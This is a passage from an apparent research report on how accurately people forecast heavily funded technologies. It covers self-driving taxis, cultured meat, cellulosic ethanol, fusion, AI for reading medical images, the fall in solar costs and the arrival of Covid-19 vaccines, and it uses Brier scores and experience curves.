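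Good Judgment Open wrote in the background to *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) that a service for early riders would count, although most people would not call that open to the public. An employee could be in the car as long as it wasn't in the driver's seat. In December 2017 the organisers added that the early rider programme "in its current capacity" was not enough. At the time, those rides still had someone behind the wheel. A reader could easily have taken the note to mean that no invitation-only programme would count, but the crowd had started losing confidence about a week before the note appeared.

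The public had to wait much longer for driverless rides. Waymo (2018) launched a paid service that December, but its cars still had safety drivers, and at first only hundreds of existing early riders could use it. In 2020 only 5% to 10% of its rides were driverless, and their passengers had signed confidentiality agreements. On 8 October 2020 Waymo (2020) opened driverless rides to all members of its public service, and it admitted new customers through its app over the following weeks. The October opening came nearly 31 months after the question resolved and more than two years after its deadline.

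The crowd's final forecast of 15% had a Brier score of 0.72. If the organisers had required a service that any adult in the area could book, the answer would have been "no" and the same forecast would have scored 0.02. The crowd was therefore badly wrong under the question's rules, but right about the event most readers would have had in mind. Because forecasters have to predict what will count under the rules, anyone who uses the forecast has to check whether the rules describe the event that matters to them.

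### What made some forecasters better

Three of the top ten forecasters in the second tournament had also been in the top ten in the first. That would be very unlikely by luck alone if they had competed against 1,600 others, but they competed against far fewer, because only people who answered many of the questions could make the list.

Kapoor and Wilde (2023), in *Peering into a crystal ball*, used the tournament data to study what separates good forecasters from bad ones. They argue that, regardless of experience or expertise, people tend to foresee an industry's development better if they notice relevant new information and revise their probabilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This advantage shrinks when uncertainty is high.

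The Chinese sales question suggests one reason it might shrink. Forecasters steadily revised their estimates as new figures came in, and each revision took them further from the answer. Updating helps only if forecasters can tell what the news implies. In an unfamiliar market, or with a technology with no track record, a weak month of sales could mean either that demand is failing or that the big orders come in December.

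### Surveys of experts

Surveys collect forecasts from people who work in the field, who should know more than a volunteer crowd. McKinsey's series is the most useful because its three rounds cover similar events. *What's next for autonomous vehicles* reports the 2021 round, in which 75 executives from car, transport and software companies gave their expectations. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports the 2023 round, and *Where to next* reports the third.

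| Round | Driverless taxis at large scale | Driverless trucks | Average slip since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | – |
| 2023 | By 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | Two to three years |
| Third | 2030 | 2032 | One to two years |

In the two years between the first two rounds, the expected dates moved back by two to three years, so on average the executives thought these products were at least as far away as before. They expected large-scale taxis to be at least five years away in 2021 and still about five years away in the third round, much as Musk's forecasts stayed at a year or less. Estimated development costs also rose by 30% to 100% between 2021 and 2023.

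The first survey may nevertheless have been fairly accurate about taxis. In 2021 the executives expected the earliest large services to appear in city centres with good weather, mainly in the United States and China. Waymo now gives about 500,000 rides a week, so this has arguably happened on time. The third survey's date of 2030 is for a global rollout, a much harder target, so part of the apparent slip comes from forecasting a different event. McKinsey may also have surveyed different people in each round. A forecast of "2026 or later", like "no earlier than", is also difficult to get wrong because it sets no latest date.

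Respondents did worse on private cars. In 2021 they expected Level 4 systems for motorway driving by 2024 or 2025, but by the third survey they thought taxis would be the first commercial use of Level 4. The date they expected for city driving in private cars had moved from 2030 to 2032. The share who thought the mass market was heading for Level 3 or above by 2035 fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in the third survey.

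The forecasts in older surveys are too long-range to score yet. LeSage, in *Transportation Experts Think Electric, Automated, and Shared Rides Will Soon Reach Wide Adoption*, describes a 2017 panel at the University of California, Davis. About 70% of its 40 members thought fully autonomous vehicles would make up more than a fifth of US car sales by 2040. That would be roughly 3 million cars a year, while Waymo's entire fleet is about 4,000. UC Davis' *The Future Car Is Driverless, Shared and Electric* adds that the panel expected Google, Tesla, Uber, GM and Lyft to lead innovation in shared, electric and autonomous vehicles. Uber and GM have since stopped developing their own driverless taxis.

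In early 2018 the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers questioned 27 experts using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. Its report, *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050*, calls the method "highly-accurate". The panel expected self-driving vehicles to make up more of the 2050 fleet than other studies did, whose forecasts averaged about 60%. Its members disagreed widely about parking and running costs.

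These panels were less independent than they may appear. McKinsey, which sells advice to the car industry, surveyed people whose companies were developing the technology. In 2021, respondents at start-ups gave earlier dates than those at traditional firms. Fehr & Peers included some of its own staff on its panel and presented the results as advice for clients, who will need more of it if the streets are about to change. The Davis institute released its survey to launch a policy initiative on the same subject. All three organizations had reasons to choose a subject that seemed urgent, though none of this shows that anyone distorted an answer.

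People in the industry could be sceptical when they weren't announcing a product. At a conference run by the energy research firm BNEF in the late 2010s, nearly three-quarters of respondents to a live poll said Americans would not be able to buy a Level 5 car before 2030. Carmakers' public statements implied that such cars would arrive around 2025, according to Greentech Media's *Not So Fast. Fully Autonomous Vehicles Are More Than a Decade Away*. That date has passed, and no Level 5 car has arrived.

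Kroesen, Milakis and van Wee (2023) found hardly any research on how views of possible transport innovations change, apart perhaps from Delphi studies.

### Who came closest

Outsiders did best on private cars and on large-scale deployment. The BNEF audience was right to doubt that anyone would soon buy a car that drives itself everywhere. While GM and Lyft were promising large services within a few years, Brooks correctly predicted that driverless taxis would spread slowly from city to city.

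Companies did better than independent forecasters on at least one question, which was when a first service would launch. Waymo missed its own end-of-2018 date for a driverless service in Phoenix by about 21 months. A reader who treated Brooks's date of 2032 as an estimate of when a taxi would go wherever passengers ask would have been wrong by at least eight years. Sceptics can therefore miss a first launch by more than the company does, especially if the company is already running a pilot.

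The tournament crowds were most useful close to a deadline, when they could respond to news. Their early forecasts were often too optimistic despite their independence from the industry, possibly because they relied on the same company announcements as everybody else.

There is too little evidence to rank these groups with confidence. Brooks made five predictions about driverless taxi services, but their outcomes all depend largely on Waymo's progress. Only three of the two tournaments' 12 self-driving questions were about whether a company would release something to customers or the public: Tesla's update, Audi's traffic jam system and Waymo's taxis. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight.

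## Which other heavily funded technologies arrived late or not at all?

Self-driving cars are only one case, and their delays might have been unusual. Meat grown from cells, ethanol made from plant waste, fusion power, and software that reads medical images also attracted heavy funding and confident predictions of when they would arrive. The meat and ethanol arrived late and on a tiny scale, and fusion power has yet to arrive. The software reached hospitals quickly, but it did not do what its most famous forecast implied.

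### Forecasts of cultured meat

Companies make cultured meat (also called cultivated or lab-grown meat) by growing animal cells in a tank of nutrients called a bioreactor. Mark Post of Maastricht University unveiled the first cultured burger in 2013. It took two years and €250,000 to develop, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin provided much of the money, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). Investors put $3.4 billion into cultured meat companies between 2016 and 2025, according to *2026 State of the Industry report / Cultivated meat, seafood, and ingredients* (2026) by the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat.

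In February 2018 Josh Tetrick, who runs the company now called Eat Just, said its cultured meat would be on the market by the end of the year. The company made the first sale on 19 December 2020, nearly two years late, when a restaurant in Singapore served a chicken nugget that was about 70% cultured. The dish cost about $17, and Eat Just lost money on it. In March 2018 another American company, Upside Foods, was aiming to have its meat in expensive restaurants by 2019. It did not get permission to sell in the United States until June 2023.

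These dates were typical. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) assembled 273 public predictions, mostly from cultured meat companies and a handful of researchers. The American magazine *Mother Jones* had already gathered 186 of them. Of the 273, 84 had resolved, and nine of those were correct. Sixty-five of the 84 were about when cultured meat would reach the market, and 56 of those were wrong, all of them too optimistic. A January 2022 update brought the market predictions to 90, with ten correct.

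Even the nine successful forecasts are less impressive than they seem. Three predicted only a minimum wait, so, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, they would have been correct even if the product had never arrived. Eat Just made another in the week of its launch. Very few people who forecast more than seven years ahead were right.

Dullaghan warns that the predictions are probably not a representative sample, because nobody searched for them systematically. Many are so vague that another reader could grade them differently, though he doubts this would change the overall results. Few came with a probability, so readers can't tell how confident the forecasters really were.

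Scoring predictions before most of them are due can also make forecasters look less accurate than they are. Suppose that in 2018 ten people each predict that a product will be on sale by a different year, from 2019 to 2028. The product arrives in 2024. At the end of 2021, only three predictions have come due, and all three are wrong. By the end of 2028, all ten have come due, and five are right. Dullaghan could grade only the predictions that had come due by 2021, which would tend to be the ones with the earliest dates. Those predictions also depended largely on one event, the first sale, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions about 65 separate technologies would be.

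But this can't explain everything, because some people had been saying since about 2010 that cultured meat was only a few years away. In the discussion of *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan suggested that people in the industry plausibly have reason to be optimistic in public, because they need to attract money, press attention and staff. If so, it would be surprising if most of their predictions came true.

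### A panel's forecast to 2051

Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang then tried to get better forecasts by paying a panel. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* describes the panel, which had five highly ranked forecasters from the forecasting website Metaculus and one cultured meat scientist. In late 2021, each member had 15 hours to estimate how much cultured meat would be sold worldwide in a year. The estimates covered only meat made mostly of animal cells and assumed that no AI powerful enough to transform the economy would come first.

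| Tonnes sold in a year | Chance by end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| Over 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| Over 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| Over 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

The panel gave a 54% chance that cultured meat sales would stay below 100,000 tonnes a year through 2051. By comparison, the world produced about 346 million tonnes of ordinary meat in 2018, not counting seafood. Consultancies such as McKinsey had projected far more cultured meat than the panel did.

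On questions about volume, the panellists' highest and lowest answers were on average 48 percentage points apart. One optimist reasoned that people can eventually replicate anything possible in nature. A sceptic replied, in effect, that an animal is already a well-optimised bioreactor. The panellists also disagreed about which past technologies to use as a reference class for cultured meat. Solar panels and genome sequencing became cheap very quickly, but both did their job in a new way, whereas cultured meat has to reproduce much of what an animal's body does.

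Rethink Priorities combined the panellists' answers in a way that favoured low numbers. It converted each probability to odds and took the geometric mean. If one person says 50% and another says 2%, their odds are 1 and 1/49, the geometric mean is 1/7, and the combined probability is 12.5%. A simple average would be 26%. The published probability that sales would pass 50 million tonnes by 2051 was 9%, although two of the panellists put it above 40%.

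In 2025 two outside reviewers, an economist and a biologist who works on cell-grown food, judged the forecast too pessimistic. They objected that the panel was small, its members could not discuss their answers, and only one of them knew the science. The reference material also appeared to overstate the price of one ingredient a thousandfold, although it is unclear how many panellists relied on it. The economist argued that companies could become profitable by selling luxury foods first, which a forecast of mass production would miss. The biologist thought the cost data were out of date.

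The economist nevertheless expected, like the panel, that sales would not reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031, and objected mainly to the figure for 2051. The economist also complained that the forecast had discouraged charitable funding, which would help make the forecast come true. If so, a later shortage of cultured meat would be weaker evidence that the panel had understood the technology.

### Cultured meat in 2026

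In 2021, 113 of the predictions in Dullaghan's collection about cultured meat reaching the market were still open. Only 18 were for dates more than five years ahead, so most have now fallen due. Many named a particular company or a meat other than chicken, and the state of the industry gives a rough idea of how accurate they were.

By early 2026 regulators had cleared seven of the 142 companies specialising in cultured meat to sell it. GFI finds that five products were on sale at some point in 2025, but that only three companies, Wildtype, Good Meat and Vow, kept up steady sales. Predictions that some company would be selling cultured salmon, pork or quail by 2026 were right, but most predictions that a particular company would be selling by then were probably wrong. Predictions about supermarkets did worse, as the first cultured meat in an American shop appeared in 2025, for a limited time,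 at one Californian grocer.

Dullaghan also found 28 predictions that cultured meat would become as cheap as ordinary meat, most of them for dates between 2024 and 2031. The three that had resolved by 2021 were wrong. Ataman (2026) reports in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* that Upside was selling chicken to Californian restaurants and campuses in November 2026, at prices the company compared to those of premium organic chicken. That is a large improvement, but premium organic chicken costs more than ordinary chicken, and Upside's product also contains soy protein and pea fibre.

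Upside says its tanks can produce over a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of this blend a year. Vow's plant in Sydney was the world's largest at the time of GFI's report, which put its capacity at no more than the low hundreds of tonnes. Together the two companies can probably make less than 1,000 tonnes a year. Output would have to double every nine months for five years to reach 100,000 tonnes by the end of 2031, so the panel's 15% now looks too high.

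Believer Meats, a cultivated-meat company, built a plant in North Carolina with capacity for over 10,000 tonnes a year. It received the last federal permission it needed in October 2025 and filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later. The plant had cost $154 million, about 11% more than planned. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that investors had put in about $390 million and effectively lost it all. According to the trade publication Protein Production Technology, the company blamed construction delays, rising costs and slow regulators, and could not raise the money to finish. Its debts exceeded $220 million. AgFunderNews' *Insolvency filing lifts lid on Believer Meats' mounting costs and stalled scale-up* reports that an Israeli court appointed a trustee to manage what was left.

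People in the cultivated meat industry disagree about whether the technology or the money held it back. In *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?*, Yaman, who spent several years in the industry, puts more weight on the engineering. Cells need amino acids to build protein, and by one estimate these alone could cost $7 to $8 per pound of meat. A single bacterium can ruin a whole batch, and the loss is greater in a bigger tank. Engineers also have to solve new problems at each tank size. For example, moving from 1,000 litres to 10,000 requires more vigorous stirring, which can burst the cells.

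Much of the work of scaling up cultured meat has to be done in sequence, because a company can't find out what goes wrong in a 10,000-litre tank until it has built one. Most companies still use bioreactors of less than 1,000 litres. Yaman expects cultured meat to need decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, as solar power did, and thinks the investment is worth the risk.

Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, argues that if cultured meat fails, it will be because of poor execution, not the science. He points to slow approvals, bans in several American states, the lack of approval in the European Union and a shortage of money for factories. Friedrich founded GFI, so he is hardly neutral, but he made one of the nine correct predictions in Dullaghan's collection. Some costs have fallen. GFI says that the liquid in which the cells grow has become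 more than 99% cheaper in a decade, and it found that amino acid prices were much lower than earlier reports had suggested.

However, a factory may not be able to make cheap meat even with cheap ingredients. GFI itself says there are few reliable figures for the cost of equipment and buildings, and that two optimistic studies commissioned by companies left out details that outsiders would need to check them. More money might have kept Believer Meats in business long enough to find out whether a factory could make cheap meat, but investment in cultured meat fell from $139 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025.

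IFT's *Alt-Meat's Long Game* argues that people who treat Believer's closure as the end of cultured meat are confusing a financing cycle with a technology cycle. That may well be right, since Upside confirmed in June 2026 that it was interested in buying the empty factory (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). But either cycle can delay a launch. Even GFI, which has good reason to welcome investment, calls funding alone "an unreliable proxy for progress".

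### Cellulosic ethanol

Most American ethanol comes from the starch in maize, which yeast can easily turn into alcohol once enzymes have broken it down into sugar. Cellulosic ethanol comes from the tougher parts of plants, such as stalks, grass and wood chips. These are plentiful, and people don't eat them. In January 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making this fuel "practical and competitive within six years". In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use rapidly growing amounts of it.

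| Year | Cellulosic fuel the 2007 law called for | Cellulosic ethanol produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million gallons | None in commercial quantities |
| 2012 | 500 million gallons | About 20,000 gallons |
| 2017 | 5.5 billion gallons | About 10 million gallons |

The target for 2022 was 16 billion gallons. The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the scheme, eventually required 630 million. Nearly all of that was gas from landfills and similar sources, which the agency had allowed to count since 2014.

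Congress set the legal targets to create the industry as well as to predict its size, so they were not quite forecasts. The law also required the agency to lower each year's requirement if it expected production to fall short, but the agency's own estimates were too high as well. For 2012 it projected about 8.7 million gallons, over 400 times what the industry made. In January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out that projection because the agency had leaned towards a high number to encourage growth, when the law required a neutral prediction.

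The guaranteed market attracted money. In 2007 the US Department of Energy offered up to $385 million towards six cellulosic ethanol plants. By the end of 2015 Abengoa, DuPont and POET-DSM had opened three large plants in Kansas and Iowa, which cost about $1 billion in total. None ran steadily at full capacity. Abengoa's American business went bankrupt in 2016, DuPont closed its plant in 2017, and POET-DSM stopped commercial production in 2019.

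The chemistry worked in the laboratory, but handling the raw material was harder. A plant's cell walls bind cellulose together with lignin, the substance that makes wood stiff. A factory has to break these walls apart with heat, steam or acid, then add enzymes, which were expensive, to release the sugars. Ordinary yeast can't ferment some of those sugars. Bales of maize stalks arrive full of soil and grit, which clog and wear out machinery. Farmers harvest the stalks during a few weeks of the year, so the factory has to store a huge, flammable pile to use during the rest of the year.

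Engineers could discover many of these problems only by running a full-sized plant. The company then had to show that each repair worked before it could sensibly build the next plant. Meanwhile, oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and maize ethanol remained cheaper. Congress could require suppliers to buy the fuel, but this did not solve technical problems such as grit getting into the machines.

### Fusion power

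A fusion plant would generate electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. Governments have paid for research since the 1950s, but most of the private money is recent. By July 2025 fusion companies had raised about $9.8 billion, up from $1.9 billion in 2021, according to the Fusion Industry Association.

In the association's annual surveys from 2021 to 2025, most member companies expected the first fusion plant to supply a grid by the end of the 2030s, and many said by 2035. These answers have stayed fairly steady, so the expected date has not slipped by a year every year. But it could have slipped by several years without changing an answer as broad as "the 2030s". Promises by individual companies are easier to check.

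| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, October 2014 | A prototype within five years and a reactor in use within ten | 2019 and 2024 | Neither appeared |
| TAE, January 2019 | A reactor on the market within five years | January 2024 | Missed |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, about 2020 | A test machine running | 2025 | By 2025 it expected to produce net energy in 2027 |
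| Helion, 2021 | A prototype that generates more electricity than it uses | 2024 | The machine started up at the end of 2024, without net electricity |
| Helion, May 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 | Not yet due |

Public projects have slipped further. ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in France, was originally due to start up in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

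Heavy funding has not turned fusion reactions into a working power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a pellet of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. Newspapers reported this as a net gain, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction released only about 1% of the energy used. If a power station could turn 40% of its heat into electricity, each shot would need to release 750 megajoules just to power those lasers, nearly 240 times what it released in 2022. The facility was not designed as a power station, and modern lasers are much more efficient, but the example shows that a scientific success can still be far from a commercial product.

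Most fusion designs must also make their own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and their walls must survive years of neutron bombardment. Engineers can test some of these parts separately, but they will learn how the parts behave together only once a machine has run for a long time, and nobody has such a machine yet.

A forecaster should count fusion as undecided, because the companies' main deadlines fall between 2028 and 2035, and fusion's failures in earlier decades are weak evidence of what nearly $10 billion of private money can achieve. However, the first few intermediate deadlines slipped, by around two years in the case of Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

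### AI for reading medical images

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Investors put billions of dollars into AI for radiology, and products followed quickly. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,000 AI tools for radiology. In some studies, AI has matched or beaten radiologists at particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on a mammogram. If Hinton's forecast had been only about accuracy at tasks like these, one could argue that it came true.

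But hospitals still needed radiologists in 2025. American training programmes offered a record number of places that year, over 1,200, and vacancies were high. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses hundreds of AI models, employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

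One reason is that a tool that is accurate on a test set can raise mostly false alarms in a clinic, where disease is rarer. Suppose a tool detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If half the scans in the test set show cancer, 95% of its alarms are right. If a clinic scans 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer, the tool finds about 48 of them but also raises about 498 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are right. Somebody has to check the false alarms, and the tool misses two or three patients with cancer.

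Most tools also look for only one or a few problems. A program may be excellent at detecting a collapsed lung, but the same X-ray could show a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and a hospital can do without a radiologist only if software covers nearly everything that matters. Accuracy can also fall when a tool moves to a hospital with different scanners or patients. And if a tool working without a doctor misses a cancer, it is not clear who is liable.

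A study of hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on other work such as advising other doctors, performing procedures and teaching. Even if software read every image instantly, 64% of the job would remain, so by the formula for serial and divisible work, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients. Whether hospitals would employ fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order once scans are quicker to read.

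The history of mammography software should have made people cautious. American regulators approved software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, insurers paid extra for it, and most clinics adopted it. In 2015 a study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that it had not made radiologists more accurate. Newer software is much better. In a Swedish trial, AI cut the number of readings that radiologists had to do by 44% without finding fewer cancers, but it took many thousands of women to establish this for one kind of scan.

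### Why failures are easier to collect

These four cases show that well-funded technologies can arrive late, but not how often they do. They are well known partly because they disappointed people. When a technology launches roughly on schedule, hardly anyone goes back to check what its makers promised.

Uneven attention can badly distort a base rate. Suppose 40 of 100 heavily funded technologies are very late and 60 are roughly on time. Journalists and researchers write about half of the very late ones but only one in 20 of the others. A reader who collects everything they wrote will find 20 technologies that were very late and three that were roughly on time, and conclude that 87% are very late, when the true figure is 40%.

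The same thing happens with the forecasts people remember. Tetrick and Hinton are easy to quote because their forecasts were definite. Many of their colleagues may have said nothing in public, or said something too unremarkable to be reported.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by choosing the cases before looking at how they turned out, for example by listing every technology that attracted more than $1 billion in a given five-year period and then tracing what happened to each. The study of clean-energy venture capital chose its companies in a similar way, by when they had raised money. Fusion would be listed as an unfinished case, along with how long it has taken so far. Leaving it out until it succeeds or its backers give up would remove one of the slowest cases and make heavily funded technologies look faster to deploy than they are.

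## Which heavily funded technologies arrived sooner than forecast?

Solar panels became cheap much faster than most official models projected, and Covid-19 vaccines reached the public months before most specialists expected. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew far more often than the roboticist Brooks foresaw. We can't use these cases to estimate how often forecasts are too cautious, because they are as famous as the failures. But a forecaster who responded to the failures by adding five years to every date would have been badly wrong about all three.

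### The experience curve

Solar panels and batteries have become cheaper in an unusually regular way. On an experience curve, also called Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ is the cost at cumulative production Q₀, C is the cost at cumulative production Q, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If a doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

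Suppose a battery costs $100 when its makers have produced a million of them, and the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. It will cost $80 after 2 million, $64 after 4 million and about $51 after 8 million. The formula doesn't include time, so the dates depend on how fast production grows. The battery will reach $51 in six years if cumulative production doubles every two years, but in 15 years if it doubles every five.

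The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. At that rate, a 20% fall in cost per doubling equals a fall of 11% a year, and solar costs did fall by roughly 10% a year for several decades.

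The choice of method matters when judging whether funding speeds up progress. If production drives costs down, a subsidy that increases sales will bring cheap panels sooner, whereas under Moore's law it will make no difference. Past data can't settle which method is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both on historical costs and found that their errors were usually similar in size and direction. Way and colleagues prefer the experience curve because more effort ought to produce more progress. They acknowledge that experience doesn't directly lower costs, but tends to accompany research and other work that does.

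### Projections of solar costs

The models that governments use to plan climate policy greatly underestimated how quickly solar power would get cheaper. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

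| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 | 26 years |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 | 11 years |
| 15% (actual) | $20 | 4 years |

The 2,905 projections came from only nine teams, so they are not independent. They also describe what would happen under a particular policy, not what the modellers expect. But the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, made the same kind of error. Its projected costs for solar electricity were consistently too high, even in its scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

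Many of the models already contained an experience curve, but their builders had added limits, such as a minimum cost for solar power and a maximum speed at which countries could install it. Without limits, a model might project panels being installed faster than was physically possible. But the modellers had little evidence for the numbers they chose, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimum. Each limit also pushed the forecasts towards more expensive and scarcer solar power.

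Forecasters may also have been afraid of looking foolish. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. A fall of 15% a year for ten years amounts to about 80%.

Forecasts of installation were also too low, though sometimes by much less. According to *pv magazine*, the forecasts that the research firm BloombergNEF makes in the first quarter have averaged about 10% below actual solar installation since 2011. The Wharton crowd also underestimated Chinese electric car sales. *pv magazine* also describes a review of 40 studies of solar, wind and battery costs. A few of the studies tracked large-scale solar prices from 2020 to 2022, but none predicted the plunge that followed when polysilicon, the panels' main raw material, became cheap again.

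Way and colleagues found that a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs based on a simple experience curve was far more accurate than the agency's or the modelling teams' projections from that time. They also tested their own version on past data for solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell within its 95% range. However, that test used actual production figures for the later years, which someone forecasting in 2010 would have had to guess.

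Experts have also been too optimistic about some energy technologies. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### How errors grow with time

Whether forecasters should have trusted the trend in solar power is best judged by testing trends across many technologies, because solar is easy to pick out in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran such a test in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each, they made forecasts from past years by assuming that the average yearly change over the previous five years would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened.

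They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a cheap product as for an expensive one. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

h + h²/m

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from unpredictable events, such as shortages and inventions, whose effects accumulate. The second comes from measuring the trend slightly wrong, which takes the forecast further off course each year.

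With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The squared error is therefore 25 times as large at ten years as at one, and the typical error is five times as large. At 20 years, the typical error is about nine times as large as at one year. With 16 years of data instead of five, the typical error at 20 years is about a third smaller.

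The method did not systematically underestimate how fast costs would fall. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Their central estimate works out at about 15 cents in 2030, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper than in 2013.

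The test was easier than a forecaster's usual task, because Farmer and Lafond had removed the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, petrol and cane sugar. In 1960 nobody could have known that solar power would clearly improve, as the transistor did, and that nuclear power would not. Way and colleagues think that most technologies never get steadily cheaper, and mention carbon capture, whose costs have not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. An experience curve is therefore useful only after costs have fallen for some years, so it can't help forecast a product that nobody has sold yet.

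A technology can arrive sooner than forecast and still take decades. In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt, or about $1,900 in 2013 money, and more than half a century of improvement was needed to bring the price below a dollar per watt.

### Forecasts of a Covid-19 vaccine

Covid-19 vaccines arrived sooner than most people who had published forecasts expected. Researchers began work in January 2020, and American regulators authorised two vaccines for emergency use that December.

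*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine specialists with a median of 25 years' experience in June and July 2020. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say* reported how Good Judgment's superforecasters answered a similar question. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) built a mathematical model from interviews with experts. In *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, Metaculus asked its users when a vaccine would reach 10 million people.

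| Forecasters | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2020 | Enough doses distributed for 25 million Americans | 9% by March 2021, 34% by September 2021 | About the start of February 2021 |
| Vaccine specialists, June–July 2020 | A vaccine available to the general public in the US or Canada | September or October 2021 | April 2021, when all American adults became eligible |
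| Model based on interviews, October 2020 | A vaccine good enough for a strict regulator | 50% by the end of April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Metaculus users | 10 million people vaccinated | September 2021 | January 2021 |

The specialists forecast when the general public could get a vaccine, and their forecasts were about six months too late. Measuring from the December authorisation would overstate the error as nine or ten months. Even their typical estimate of the earliest date was June 2021, according to CTV News' *COVID-19 vaccine for general public unlikely before fall 2021*. Ordinary people did about as well. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, put the same questions to about 2,000 Americans and Canadians, whose median answers were August and September 2021, though individual answers varied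 far more than the specialists' did.

The superforecasters' 9% has a Brier score of 0.83. One bad score doesn't prove that 9% was unreasonable in May, when no vaccine had finished a large trial, and all four forecasts in the table depended on the same few vaccines. As evidence came in, the superforecasters raised their average forecast from 5% in May to 70% in September and 98% in December, according to a forecaster writing in UnHerd in December 2020. The writer suspects that the early forecasts relied too much on how long vaccines normally take and on experts who were trying not to raise hopes.

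The people funding COVID-19 vaccines predicted their arrival more accurately than most outsiders. American officials spoke of early 2021. A common estimate of 12 to 18 months, attributed to experts in *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020), was also nearly right. President Trump said there could be a vaccine before the November election, which was about a month too early.

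### What the vaccine money bought

Vaccine developers usually finish a small trial before they pay for a bigger one, and build large factories only when they are fairly sure the vaccine works. This saves money if the vaccine fails, but it means that steps that could overlap happen one after another. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, paid companies to overlap them. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, found that companies combined or overlapped trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human trials, and began large-scale manufacturing before they had results. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

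Suppose a vaccine trial takes nine months and a factory takes eight months and $400 million to build. A company that waits for the result can start production after 17 months. If it builds during the trial, it can start after nine, but it wastes the $400 million if the vaccine fails. The specialists in the 2020 survey gave the first large trial a 40% chance of failing. At those odds the expected waste is $160 million, which is too much for many companies but very little for a government whose economy has shut down.

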